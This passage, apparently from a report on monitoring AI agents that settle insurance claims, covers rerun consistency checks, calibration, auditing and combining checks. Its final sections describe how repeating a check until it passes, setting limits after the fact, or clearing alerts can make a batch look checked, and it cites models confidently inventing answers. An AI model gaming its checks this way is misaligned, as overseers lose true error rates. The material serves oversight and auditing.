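repeatability limit = 1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.77*s*.

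The operator can estimate *s* by running each of several comparable claims twice. If *d* is the difference within a pair of runs and *n* is the number of pairs, then *s* = √(Σ*d*² ÷ 2*n*). *Robotic tests for position sense and movement discrimination in the upper limb* used this formula for people who took the same movement test twice.

In storm claims, the agent may have to estimate how much value an old roof had lost, so even acceptable amounts vary a little. Suppose five pairs of runs differ by $50, $100, $150, $200 and $250. Then *s* is √(137,500 ÷ 10), or about $117, and the limit is about $325. If two runs on a new claim give $11,000 and $11,200, the $200 difference is ordinary, but a $1,000 difference, such as between $11,000 and $10,000, is far beyond the limit. A real estimate of *s* needs many more than five pairs.

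Even when nothing is wrong, about one pair in 20 exceeds the limit, so 1,000 claims would produce about 50 alerts. The limit also has to rise with the number of runs, because the gap between the highest and lowest results tends to widen as runs are added. Bozonnet gives 3.3*s* for three results, and the same calculation gives about 3.9*s* for five. If the insurer ran each claim five times and kept the limit at 2.77*s*, ordinary variation alone would raise an alert on about 29% of claims.

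An agent's amounts often do not follow a normal distribution. A run that overlooks a $3,000 invoice is off by exactly $3,000, while the other runs may match to the cent. Suppose a share *f* of the test pairs differ by an amount *D* and the rest match. Then *s* = *D* × √(*f* ÷ 2), and the limit becomes 1.96 × *D* × √*f*. Once *f* exceeds about 26%, the limit is larger than *D*, so a missing invoice raises no alert. An agent that overlooks the invoice in two out of five runs exceeds that share, because 48% of its pairs differ. The insurer should therefore estimate *s* only from results that people have confirmed as acceptable. It should also express differences as percentages or assess small and large claims separately.

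A statistically unusual difference can be too small to matter. If *s* is $2, the limit is about $5.50, so a $20 difference between two runs on an $11,000 claim exceeds it. Normal variation can also be too large to accept. If *s* is $800, two runs may differ by $2,200 without anything unusual happening. ISO points out that a difference within unavoidable random error does not establish a real deviation. That helps a laboratory compare two batches of material, but the insurer still has to pay one amount, and it could be $2,200 too low.

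The insurer should therefore first decide how large a difference it can tolerate, such as 5% of the amount, and raise an alert when runs differ by more. It can then use the repeatability limit to check whether the agent is precise enough to stay within that tolerance. Differences above the repeatability limit but within the tolerance are worth recording, because the same fault could cost more on another claim.

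*Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye scans, follows ISO in dividing accuracy into precision (how closely repeated results agree) and trueness (how close they are to the correct value). A repeatability limit concerns only precision, so an agent that always applies the deductible once per building passes even though its result is $1,000 off. The limit also assumes unchanged conditions. If the insurer uses a different model for the second run, it has to measure the normal difference between the two models separately.

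### How many matching decisions to require

Suppose the agent only decides whether to pay or refuse a claim, and each run is wrong with probability *p*. If all *n* runs must match, the chance of an alert is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If four matching runs out of five are enough to avoid an alert, only a 3–2 split raises one, with probability 10*p*²(1 − *p*)².

| Matching runs required | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
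|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 27% | 75% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 41% | 94% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1% | 8% | 62.5% | 0% |

Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* does not change these probabilities. A claim the agent gets wrong in 90% of runs therefore raises alerts as often as one it gets right in 90% of runs.

The best rule depends on how the errors are distributed. The next table applies the same rules to the two invented agents from the discussion of repeated runs. On 1,000 claims, the first agent has a 10% chance of error on each claim in every run, while the second is always wrong on 50 claims and wrong half the time on another 100. The insurer releases an answer when enough runs agree on it.

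| Matching runs required | First agent: alerts | First agent: wrong answers released | Second agent: alerts | Second agent: wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 270 | 1 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 410 | 0.01 | 94 | 53 |
| 4 of 5 | 81 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 69 |

With the first agent, requiring four matching runs instead of five avoids about 329 alerts and releases less than half an extra wrong answer. If a person reviews every alert and always decides correctly, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when a wrong answer costs more than about 730 reviews. With the second agent, the same change avoids 31 alerts but releases 16 more wrong answers, so the stricter rule is worthwhile once a wrong answer costs more than two reviews. The insurer needs a sample of claims with known answers to choose sensibly between the rules.

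### Calibrating on checked cases

Mouzouni uses such a sample to decide whether to trust a system that the operator can only query from outside. The method is a form of conformal calibration, which uses results on checked cases to give a guarantee about new ones.

1. The operator draws a random sample of *n* cases and runs each one several times, ten in the main experiments.
2. A program groups matching answers and ranks the groups by frequency.
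3. A person checks whether the top-ranked answer to each case is right.
4. The operator divides the number of right top answers by *n* + 1 to get the reliability level.

If the top amount is right on 92 of 99 sampled claims, the reliability level is 92 ÷ 100, or 92%. Dividing by *n* + 1 instead of the sample size *n* counts one unseen claim as a failure, which makes the figure slightly cautious.

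The operator can also ask for higher confidence and accept a list of candidate answers instead of a single one. Each sampled case gets a score equal to the rank of its right answer, or infinity if no run found it. For a target of 1 − *α*, the operator takes the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up, and keeps that many top answers for every new case. Suppose the right amount ranked first on 92 of the 99 claims, ranked second on five and never appeared on two. For 95% confidence, *k* is 95 and the 95th smallest score is 2, so the list must contain the top two amounts. For 98%, *k* is 98 and the 98th smallest score is infinite, so no list is long enough.

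The guarantee assumes that the sampled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest *k* with probability at least *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. The guarantee holds however bad the agent is, but it fails if somebody picks the sample by hand or the provider updates the model afterwards. An insurer that calibrated on burst pipes in spring could not rely on it for storm damage in autumn.

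Like the residual error rate, the guaranteed 92% is an average across claims. It can hide a cluster of errors on one policy form, and the chance of a right amount on any particular claim may differ from 92%. Mouzouni acknowledges that no one can guarantee the same coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. The guarantee also averages over the samples that the operator might have drawn. If the agent's top answer is right on 95% of all cases and a person checks 50 of them, the reliability level will exceed 95% in about 28% of samples.

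The reliability level also cannot serve as an alert, because it rates the whole agent rather than individual claims. The operator could instead calibrate a minimum share of runs, list every amount that appears in at least that share for each claim, and flag any claim whose list does not contain exactly one amount. Mouzouni tested such lists with three models on two benchmarks, and the lists contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended.

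All five of Mouzouni's benchmarks consist of single questions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work in many steps. GPT-4.1's reliability level ranged from 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions, to 69.9% on the programming tasks of HumanEval. When Mouzouni set a target of 90%, the lists contained a right answer on only 70.7% of the HumanEval tasks. Every run had failed on 26.8% of these tasks, so by the method's logic no list could have met the target, but the software still returned lists of up to two answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the paper reports coverage of 83.8% in its main results and about 98% in two later comparisons that seem to use the same setup.

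On HumanEval and TruthfulQA, the software grouped answers by whether a test program or a language model had marked them correct, which an insurer cannot do with a new claim.

Mouzouni also proposes to stop the runs early when one answer has a clear lead. After *k* runs, the lead is the difference between the shares of the top two answers, and the runs stop once it exceeds

√(2 ln(2*Ck*² ÷ *δ*) ÷ *k*),

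where *C* is the number of different answers and *δ* the accepted risk of picking the wrong front-runner. Mouzouni reports that early stopping cut the average from 20 runs to about 10 with almost no change in coverage. However, with the *δ* of 5% used in the experiments, the printed formula cannot stop before the 20th run even if every run agrees. The savings probably came from a looser rule. A correct early stop also establishes only which answer the agent gives most often, and that answer can be wrong.

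### When the server causes the difference

Some divergence comes from the software that runs the model. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most serving software uses prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for the part already processed. Reusing these results can change the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers, and the small shift in the total occasionally changes the next token. If that token belongs to a tool call, the rest of the run can take a different course.

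*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect of prefix caching on 80 tool-use tasks, with the temperature at zero, a fixed random seed and one request at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token for all ten combinations of model, software and number format. Turning caching on changed the agent's course of action on 36% to 91% of tasks.

Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, made the effect larger. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on the serving program llama.cpp, caching changed 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. Near-ties between two candidate tokens were hardly more common in the quantised versions, but caching disturbed the gap between the candidates several times as much. Using 16-bit arithmetic with the 4-bit parameters lowered the rate to 33.4%, so most of the increase came from how the program calculates with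 quantised parameters.

These figures compare cached runs with uncached ones, but two cached runs can also differ, depending on what the server processed before them. In one test, a second cache, which is on by default in llama.cpp, raised the share of tasks whose results changed on repetition from 1.2% to 38.8%. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the same model produced different outputs in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, although it always picked its most likely token.

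Few of these differences change whether an answer is right. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed the four-bit model's output 45.4% of the time but changed whether the answer was correct on only 12 problems (2.4%). Across all formats tested, 13 of 1,300 answers became right with caching and 7 became wrong, a split that could easily be chance. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) had earlier found higher accuracy with caching in 8 of 9 conditions, but the larger experiment did not reproduce this. An alert that compared the raw text would have gone off on nearly half of the 500 problems, so an operator should compare the extracted amounts.

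The experiment covered small open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card, and hosted models may behave differently. Still, an insurer should measure normal variation with the software, number format and cache settings it uses for live claims, and measure it again when any of them changes. Disabling the second cache made requests about 5% slower. Removing every source of variation would make the check useless, though, because runs that always match never raise an alert.

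### What to do after an alert

An operator can withhold the result, run the agent again, take the majority answer or ask a person. The table compares these responses for the second invented agent, whose three runs disagree on 75 of 1,000 pay-or-refuse decisions. It assumes that the person is always right.

| Response to a split | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Residual error rate | Work or delay |
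|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 925 | 62.5 | 6.8% | 75 claims held |
| Two more runs, release if four of five match | 944 | 72 | 7.6% | 150 runs, 56 claims held |
| Take the majority | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | none |
| Ask a person | 1,000 | 62.5 | 6.3% | 75 reviews |

Taking the majority answer after a split cancels the benefit of the alert. A 2–1 split in favour of the right answer has a probability of 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and one in favour of the wrong answer 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority in a split is therefore right with probability 1 − *p*, the same as a single run. Averaging does not solve the problem for amounts either. If one run includes the garage invoice and arrives at $11,000 while another leaves it out and arrives at $8,000, the average of $9,500 is wrong whether or not the invoice belongs in the total. Averages make sense only for small differences, such as those from estimating the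 value of an old roof.

Two further runs work well on claims that the agent usually gets right. With *p* = 0.1, they reduce the share of claims held from 27% to about 7% and raise wrong releases only from 0.10% to 0.13%. On coin-toss claims, however, they turn a quarter of the splits into releases, half of which are wrong. The insurer has to fix the number of extra runs in advance, because an agent that can repeat the check until it passes will eventually get almost any unstable error through.

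Withholding suits cases where delay does little harm, but it can leave much of the work undone, as it did when Mehta required three runs to agree. *From Debate to Decision* proposes a middle course for systems in which several agents debate a question. It combines the agents' stated probabilities and calibrates the result. The system acts alone only if a single answer remains, and otherwise defers the decision.

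A person can settle a disagreement fastest when given both answers and the point where the runs diverged. In the garage example, the reviewer needs to look at only one invoice. The insurer could also pay the undisputed $8,000 immediately and hold the remaining $3,000 until someone has reviewed it.

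## What miss rate remains when the checks are combined, and how is it measured?

The remaining miss rate is the share of errors that both checks miss, which cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates alone. If self-review and reruns each miss 40% of errors, together they miss 16% if their misses are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. An operator can measure it only by checking results against correct answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for an agent that both reviewed its finished work and repeated the whole task.

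### When miss rates multiply

Suppose again that the insurer's agent gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Self-review and a comparison of three runs each miss 40 of the 100 errors. The insurer sends a claim to a person if either check flags it, and that person always finds the right amount, so an error reaches the recipient only if both checks miss it. These rates are illustrative but close to those of Luo and colleagues' terminal agents and Mehta's runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

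The two checks are independent, in the sense used here, if the reruns miss the same share of the errors that self-review missed as they do of all errors. They would then miss 40% of the 40 remaining errors, leaving 16. This definition applies only to wrong results. The insurer cannot test for independence by counting how often both checks flag the same claim across all 1,000 claims, because both flag wrong results more often than right ones and will therefore often flag the same claims even if they are independent.

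Without independence, only limits are certain. The errors that both checks miss are among the 40 that self-review misses, so there can't be more than 40. There may be none, if self-review catches all 40 errors that the reruns miss. In general, with miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>,

max(0, *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> − 1) ≤ combined miss rate ≤ min(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>).

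The lower limit on the combined miss rate is above zero when two checks are so weak that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if one check misses 70 of 100 errors and the other misses 60, both checks must miss at least 30 of the same errors, because 70 and 60 add up to 30 more than 100.

The share of errors that both checks miss depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses. If each check misses 40% of errors, both miss (16 + 24*ρ*)% of them. This is 16% when the misses are uncorrelated, 28% at a correlation of 0.5, and 40% at a perfect correlation.

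Stable errors push the number that escape both checks towards 40. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors come from misread clauses that both checks always miss. Each check then misses 10 of the other 70. If those misses are independent, about 1.4 of the 70 escape both checks (10 × 10 ÷ 70). Roughly 31 errors therefore remain, almost twice the 16 predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

The same problem affects agents that test their own programs. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanation or tests. The insurer could therefore withhold the agent's explanation from the reviewer, although the paper leaves open whether that is enough when both agents use the same model.

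The checks can also rely on the same evidence. If a scan is missing a digit from a number, self-review and reruns that read that scan will all confirm the wrong number. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a program given only the checks' reports cannot tell whether they confirm a result independently or all depend on one piece of evidence.

Missing information can also defeat both checks. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested three models on 500 unanswerable questions, and between 88% and 93% of the responses were confident inventions. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 detection methods did worse than guessing, including methods that compared repeated answers and methods that asked a model to judge them. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before scoring. At the insurer, a simple script could stop a claim whose file lacks the page with the deductible, before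 the agent assumes the usual $1,000 on every run.

### What the second check costs

Adding a second check also flags more correct amounts. The false-alarm rate is 10% for self-review and 33% for reruns. If the false alarms are independent, a correct amount passes both checks with probability 0.90 × 0.67, or about 60%, so the insurer releases about 543 of the 900 correct amounts and flags the other 357. The number flagged could be as low as 297 if the false alarms overlap as much as possible, or as high as 387 if they don't overlap at all.

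| Check | Wrong amounts released | Right amounts released | Coverage | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review alone | 40 | 810 | 85% | 4.7% |
| Reruns alone | 40 | 603 | 64% | 6.2% |
| Both, independent misses | 16 | 543 | 56% | 2.9% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 28 | 543 | 57% | 4.9% |
| Both, same errors missed | 40 | 543 | 58% | 6.9% |

Adding reruns can raise the residual error rate. If both checks miss the same 40 errors, the reruns remove 267 correct amounts from the released batch and no wrong ones, so the rate rises from 4.7% to 6.9%. If the checks share more than about 27 misses, each released amount is more likely to be wrong than with self-review alone, even though the insurer may release fewer wrong amounts in total.

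### Nine self-checks instead of one

Samanta and colleagues had a model check each of its answers nine times, then compared three rules for using the nine verdicts to decide whether to send an answer back for correction. The last two columns below show the results nine independent checks would achieve, calculated from the result for a single check.

| Rule for flagging | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Wrong flagged, if independent | Right left alone, if independent |
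|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 68.3% | 66.9% | – | – |
| At least one of nine objects | 94.6% | 30.9% | over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| Majority objects | 70.2% | 69.9% | 88% | 86% |
| All nine object | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.2% | over 99.9% |

If the nine checks were independent, the "at least one" rule would let through about 3 wrong answers in 100,000. It actually let through 5,400 in 100,000 (5.4%). A majority of nine did little better than one check, which suggests that each model mostly repeated its verdicts. Some of the apparent dependence may come from averaging over eight models and six sets of questions, since some are harder to check than others.

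The "at least one" rule would leave 5 errors among the amounts released for the insurer's claims, a residual error rate of 1.9%. But it would release only 28% of the claims, so people would have to work through the other 72%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains that later checks add less because, as with repeated runs, the errors that survive are mostly those that were hard to catch from the start. In a worked model, half of the answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of errors, the correlation between checks is 0.3 and there are no false alarms. After two checks, 13.3% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 8.3% if the checks were independent. After five checks, the figures are 4.7% and 0.24%, so an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 20.

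Han's numbers come from a model with invented parameters, but an operator can estimate the correlation between misses from two verdicts on each known error. If a check misses 40 of 100 errors each time, and 28 of the errors are missed both times, the correlation is (0.28 − 0.16) ÷ 0.24, or 0.5. Han advises changing the model, the type of check or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

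### The closest published measurements

Several studies measured both a model's judgement of its own answers and its consistency across repeated answers, but didn't report how many errors escaped both checks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes BSDetector, a 2023 method that averages the two signals. *HalluScan* compared them on 600 responses. The model's rating of its own confidence scored 0.688 at ranking wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, and consistency scored 0.638, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores don't show whether the two signals catch the same errors.

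In Mehta's test on agents, adding confidence ratings to run consistency brought no benefit. But a confidence rating from one extra request is a much weaker check than a review in which the agent reopens the file or runs a test.

One of Chauhan's comparisons allows a rough estimate of the overlap. GPT-4o answered 500 short questions from HaluEval, a set that tends to provoke false answers. The best judge of these answers was GPT-4o itself, so the comparison is between self-review and agreement among repeated answers. The two checks gave different verdicts on 23.6% of the wrong answers.

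About 74% of the 500 answers counted as consistent. Chauhan doesn't state how many were wrong, but the widths of the confidence intervals suggest 340 to 375. Even if every right answer was consistent, at least 62% of the wrong ones must have been too. Self-review can have caught at most 23.6 percentage points of that 62%, because the two checks disagreed no more often than that. At least about 38% of the wrong answers therefore got past both checks. Each check scored 0.579 on these questions, barely better than guessing, so a thorough review of agent work could do much better.

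### Why rates from different tasks do not combine

The 40% for self-review is similar to a result from command-line tasks, and the 40% for reruns is similar to one from questions about encyclopedia articles. Multiplying them assumes that the two checks are independent and that each rate would hold on insurance claims.

The miss rate of rerun checks varies especially widely between tasks. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from seven datasets, usually ten times per question, and grouped the answers by meaning. An alert that fires when answers fall into different groups would have missed the errors where all the answers fell into one group. These made up 39% of errors on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general questions, and 99% on summaries of invented financial texts with easily confused names.

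The financial texts are more like insurance files, but part of the 99% may come from grouping that was too coarse. With GPT-5.4, the group-based measure scored 0.492 on the summaries, no better than guessing, while a measure that kept small differences in meaning scored 0.750, so some answers must have differed in ways the grouping hid. Comparing dollar amounts directly would avoid this problem.

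For cases in which all answers matched, Pawar and colleagues also tested a second signal, the probability the model gave to its own words. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in these cases had a higher probability than the median right answer. Flagging every answer below that median would catch the other wrong answers, but would also flag about half of the right ones.

### Auditing released results

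The most direct way to measure the remaining miss rate is to have people recalculate a sample of released results from the file. As with conformal calibration, the sample must be random and come from the same kind of claims as the results it describes. The auditors should calculate each amount before they see the agent's figure, and use the original documents where they can. Otherwise they may repeat the agent's mistake.

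If an audit finds no errors, the residual error rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* audited claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean audit one time in 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is close to

upper 95% limit = 3 ÷ *n*.

By the rule of three, if an audit of n claims finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The limit is about 1% for 300 claims and 10% for 30. If the audit finds one error in 300 claims, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two errors it is about 2.1%.

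The insurer would learn much about the overlap between its checks from an audit of that size. At a residual error rate of 2.9%, 300 claims would contain about 9 errors, and at 6.9% about 21. A sample of 30 claims would contain only about one or two errors, too few to tell the two rates apart.

Calculating the miss rate requires the number of errors the checks caught as well as the residual error rate. Suppose the insurer estimates that 16 errors got through. If the flagged claims contain 84 errors, the checks missed 16 of 100, or 16%. If the flagged claims contain only 4, the checks missed 16 of 20, or 80%, even though the estimated number of errors in the released batch is the same.

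The insurer therefore needs to count errors among both released and flagged claims. Suppose it releases 559 claims and flags 441. An audit of 300 released claims finds 9 errors, which suggests about 17 among all 559. A check of 100 flagged claims finds 19 errors, which suggests about 84 among all 441. The checks therefore missed an estimated 17 of 101 errors, a miss rate of 17%. Because the sample contains only 9 missed errors, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 27%, and allowing for the uncertainty in the 84 would widen it.

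To learn how the two checks overlap, the insurer also has to run both on every audited claim and record each verdict. If it skips the reruns whenever self-review flags a claim, it can't know which of the errors found by self-review the reruns would also have caught.

The number of errors limits what any test of a check can show. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested whether replacing doubtful answers improved accuracy. A replacement can help only where the first answer was wrong, and one test set contained just four such answers. A significant result required six changes in the same direction, so even a perfect method would have failed the test. By chance alone, five changes would all go the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit, and six would do so 3.1% of the time.

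Sethi also found that none of the checks had replaced any answers on 60 school mathematics problems, so comparing accuracy with and without them did not test the checks. An insurer that tests a new check on 40 claims with a 10% error rate would have about four errors for it to catch. The insurer should estimate the number of errors beforehand and afterwards report how often the check raised a flag.

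### Planted cases

Collecting errors the agent makes on its own takes a lot of work. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, people have to verify about 10,000 claims to find 100 errors. An operator can instead use test cases with known answers, or plant errors and count how many the checks catch.

Where the operator plants an error determines which checks it tests. If the insurer changes a correct settlement from $11,000 to $10,000 and asks the agent to review it, the test covers only self-review. Reruns start from the unchanged file, so they would give $11,000 and expose the planted figure every time. To test both checks together, the insurer has to give the agent whole claims whose correct settlements are known and wait for it to make its own mistakes.

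Models can miss even crude errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts that people had extracted from publications, and asked a language model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed two swapped columns and swapped rows, and cited page numbers as support for the misplaced entries. It caught one of four insertions of unrelated text.

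The result of such a test depends on which errors the operator plants. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 errors in scientific manuscripts, including altered numbers, reversed conclusions and overstated claims. One error changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place but left the correct figure elsewhere. A reviewer can find an error like this by comparing two passages, but that comparison wouldn't help with a clause the agent has misunderstood.

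In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one system, Reviewer3, found 35.4% of planted errors about experiments but only 10.0% of those in reasoning. At those rates, it would find about 30% of the errors in a test set with four experimental errors for every reasoning error, and about 15% if the proportions were reversed. An insurer should therefore measure detection separately for each error type and weight the results by how common the types are in its audits.

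Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well self-review works. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when they seemed to come from outside. Jin and colleagues likewise found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Han therefore recommends measuring a check on errors the agent itself has made.

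Errors taken from a weaker model can also be too easy to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step mathematics, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check each other's work. All three identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

A compromise is to keep the files in which auditors have found real errors and rerun the complete process on them. These errors are the agent's own, but if most of them were found through the checks or customer complaints, the collection is biased and contains few of the stable errors that go unnoticed. Errors from random audits don't have this bias, so the insurer should label them separately.

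### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many errors exist without auditing the released results. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

For errors, the two catches are the errors found by self-review and those found by reruns. People first have to remove the false alarms. If the checks find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> errors and *b* of them are the same, then

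estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *b*.

Suppose two checks each find 60 of the 100 errors. If the checks were independent, both would find the same 36, and the estimated total would be 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which is correct. But if both find the same 48, the estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 48 = 75. Together the checks have found 72 different errors (60 + 60 − 48), so the estimate implies that 3 remain undetected, but the actual number is 28.

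The estimate fails because both checks find the same easy errors. Among the 72 errors that at least one check caught, the overlap is about what two independent checks would produce. The overlap therefore gives a rough count of the errors the checks can catch, but no information about the 28 they cannot.

More claims won't fix this. Both checks found 48 errors, self-review alone found another 12, and reruns alone found another 12. The insurer sees only these counts, which are compatible with any number of errors that both checks missed. The estimate of 3 missed errors depends on assuming that the two checks are independent.

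If the checks specialise in different errors, the estimate is too high instead. With 25 shared errors, it would be 144 errors in total and 49 unseen, when only 5 are actually unseen. Self-review and reruns by one model are more likely to miss the same errors, so the insurer should treat the estimate as a probable minimum. A capture-recapture estimate of 30 unseen errors makes an audit urgent, but an estimate of 3 does not justify skipping one.

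### When an estimate goes out of date

A new model can change both the number and the kind of errors an agent makes. Suppose the insurer's checks miss 28 of 100 errors, and an improved model avoids half of the 72 errors the checks caught but none of the 28 they missed. The agent now makes 64 errors, and the miss rate rises from 28% to 44%. The insurer still releases 28 wrong amounts. If it applied the old miss rate to the new total, it would expect only 18.

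Two studies suggest that this can happen. In *Hard2Verify*, errors by stronger models were harder to catch. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) draws on 265,000 sampled answers to science and mathematics questions. It argues that agreement between answers is a usable sign of correctness for mid-tier models, but is least reliable for an over-confident frontier model.

A new mix of claims can also raise the share of stable errors, even when the model and the checks stay the same. Tests that an agent wrote for its own program can lose their value too, because they cover only the behaviour the agent considered. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that a later change can break something else while every test still passes.

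The insurer should therefore keep a small random audit running and repeat the larger one whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the policy forms or the software that runs the agent. It shouldn't pool the old and new results until it has compared them. If 300 clean audits came from before a model change and 30 from after it, the limit for the new model is 10%, not 1%.

### Small errors over many steps

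So far each claim has counted as one result, but agents often carry out long chains of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that errors accumulate over multiple reasoning steps. If a share *r* of checked steps is wrong, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the final result, the chance of a wrong result after *n* steps is

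1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Steps | *r* = 0.1% | *r* = 1% | *r* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |

A residual error rate of 1% per step spoils nearly one in five results after 20 steps. Keeping the final error rate at 1% would require an error rate of at most about 0.05% in each of the 20 steps. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 6,000 audited steps without an error to support that figure.

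The formula again assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If errors occur together, for instance because one misread policy affects five later steps, the final error rate is lower than the formula gives, and could be as low as 1% in the 20-step example. If no two errors occurred in the same run, it could be as high as 20%. Some step errors also do no harm, because a later step corrects them or doesn't use the faulty value.

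Checking after every step can stop an error before it spreads, but it also adds false alarms. If each check has a 10% false-alarm rate and the alarms are independent, 88% of entirely correct 20-step runs would trigger at least one. The insurer could limit the checks to steps with serious consequences, such as reading the deductible, and use a script for the arithmetic. It should still audit the final amounts on finished claims, because this measures the combined effect of all the steps without assuming anything about how their errors are related.

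## What can outsiders conclude from checks they cannot see?

Outsiders can estimate how often a private process releases wrong results if they can submit cases whose answers they know. They can't determine from the results alone whether a check ran on a particular case, or what share of the errors it missed. For that they need evidence from inside the process, such as a report from protected hardware or the findings of an auditor who has seen the files.

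### Three claims in one sentence

An insurer might write that every settlement passes self-review and a three-run consistency check. A reader could take this to mean that the checks exist, that they ran on a particular claim, or that they catch a known share of errors.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checks exist | The program, instructions and limits, or a demonstration | The insurer skips them for some claims |
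| They ran on this claim | A record linking the file, the version of the check, every run and the verdict to the released amount | The checks miss the error |
| They miss 40% of errors | Wrong amounts that somebody identified independently, and a count of those the checks flagged | Live claims differ from the tested ones |

For the storm claim with the misread deductible, the insurer could prove that both checks ran, and the amount would still be wrong. Collecting more such records wouldn't reveal how often the checks miss errors, because a log of passed checks doesn't show which amounts were wrong.

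### Repeating a check until it passes

An operator can report only true facts and still mislead. For example, the invented agent is always wrong on 50 of 1,000 pay-or-refuse claims and wrong half the time on another 100. If the insurer runs each claim three times and holds any claim on which the runs disagree, it releases 925 decisions on average, of which 62.5 are wrong.

Now suppose the insurer repeats the three-run check on every held claim until all three runs agree. On a coin-toss claim they agree one time in four, so this takes four attempts on average, and the decision that finally passes is wrong half the time. The insurer then releases 50 wrong decisions from this group plus the 50 stable errors, which makes 100 wrong decisions in 1,000, the same 10% as with no check. It can still truthfully report that every file contains three matching runs.

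For a claim with error probability *p*, the decision that finally passes is wrong with probability

*p*³ ÷ (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

At *p* = 0.1 this is only 0.14%. An agent with *p* = 0.1 on every claim would release all 1,000 decisions with one or two errors, so repetition isn't always harmful. But the two agents leave equally clean records. The deception can also be unintentional, since software that automatically retries failed jobs will cause it if it counts a disagreement as a failure.

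The total number of runs would reveal the practice. The honest check takes 3,000 runs, while repeating it until it passes takes about 3,900.

### Hidden limits and dismissed alerts

In the garage example, where one run gives $11,000 and another $8,000, the difference is 27% of the larger amount. This difference raises an alert if the limit is 5% but not if it is 30%. In both cases the insurer can say that no released amount exceeded its divergence limit. An insurer that sets the limit after seeing the results can make any batch pass.

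Alerts can also lose their effect after they go off. If a clerk closes all 75 alerts on the pay-or-refuse claims by accepting the majority decision, the error rate returns to 10%, even though it would be true that staff reviewed every alert.

A reported miss rate may be the best of many attempts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one AI laboratory tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If an insurer tested 27 versions of a check, each with a true miss rate of 40%, on separate samples of 50 errors, the best would show a miss rate of about 26% by luck alone.

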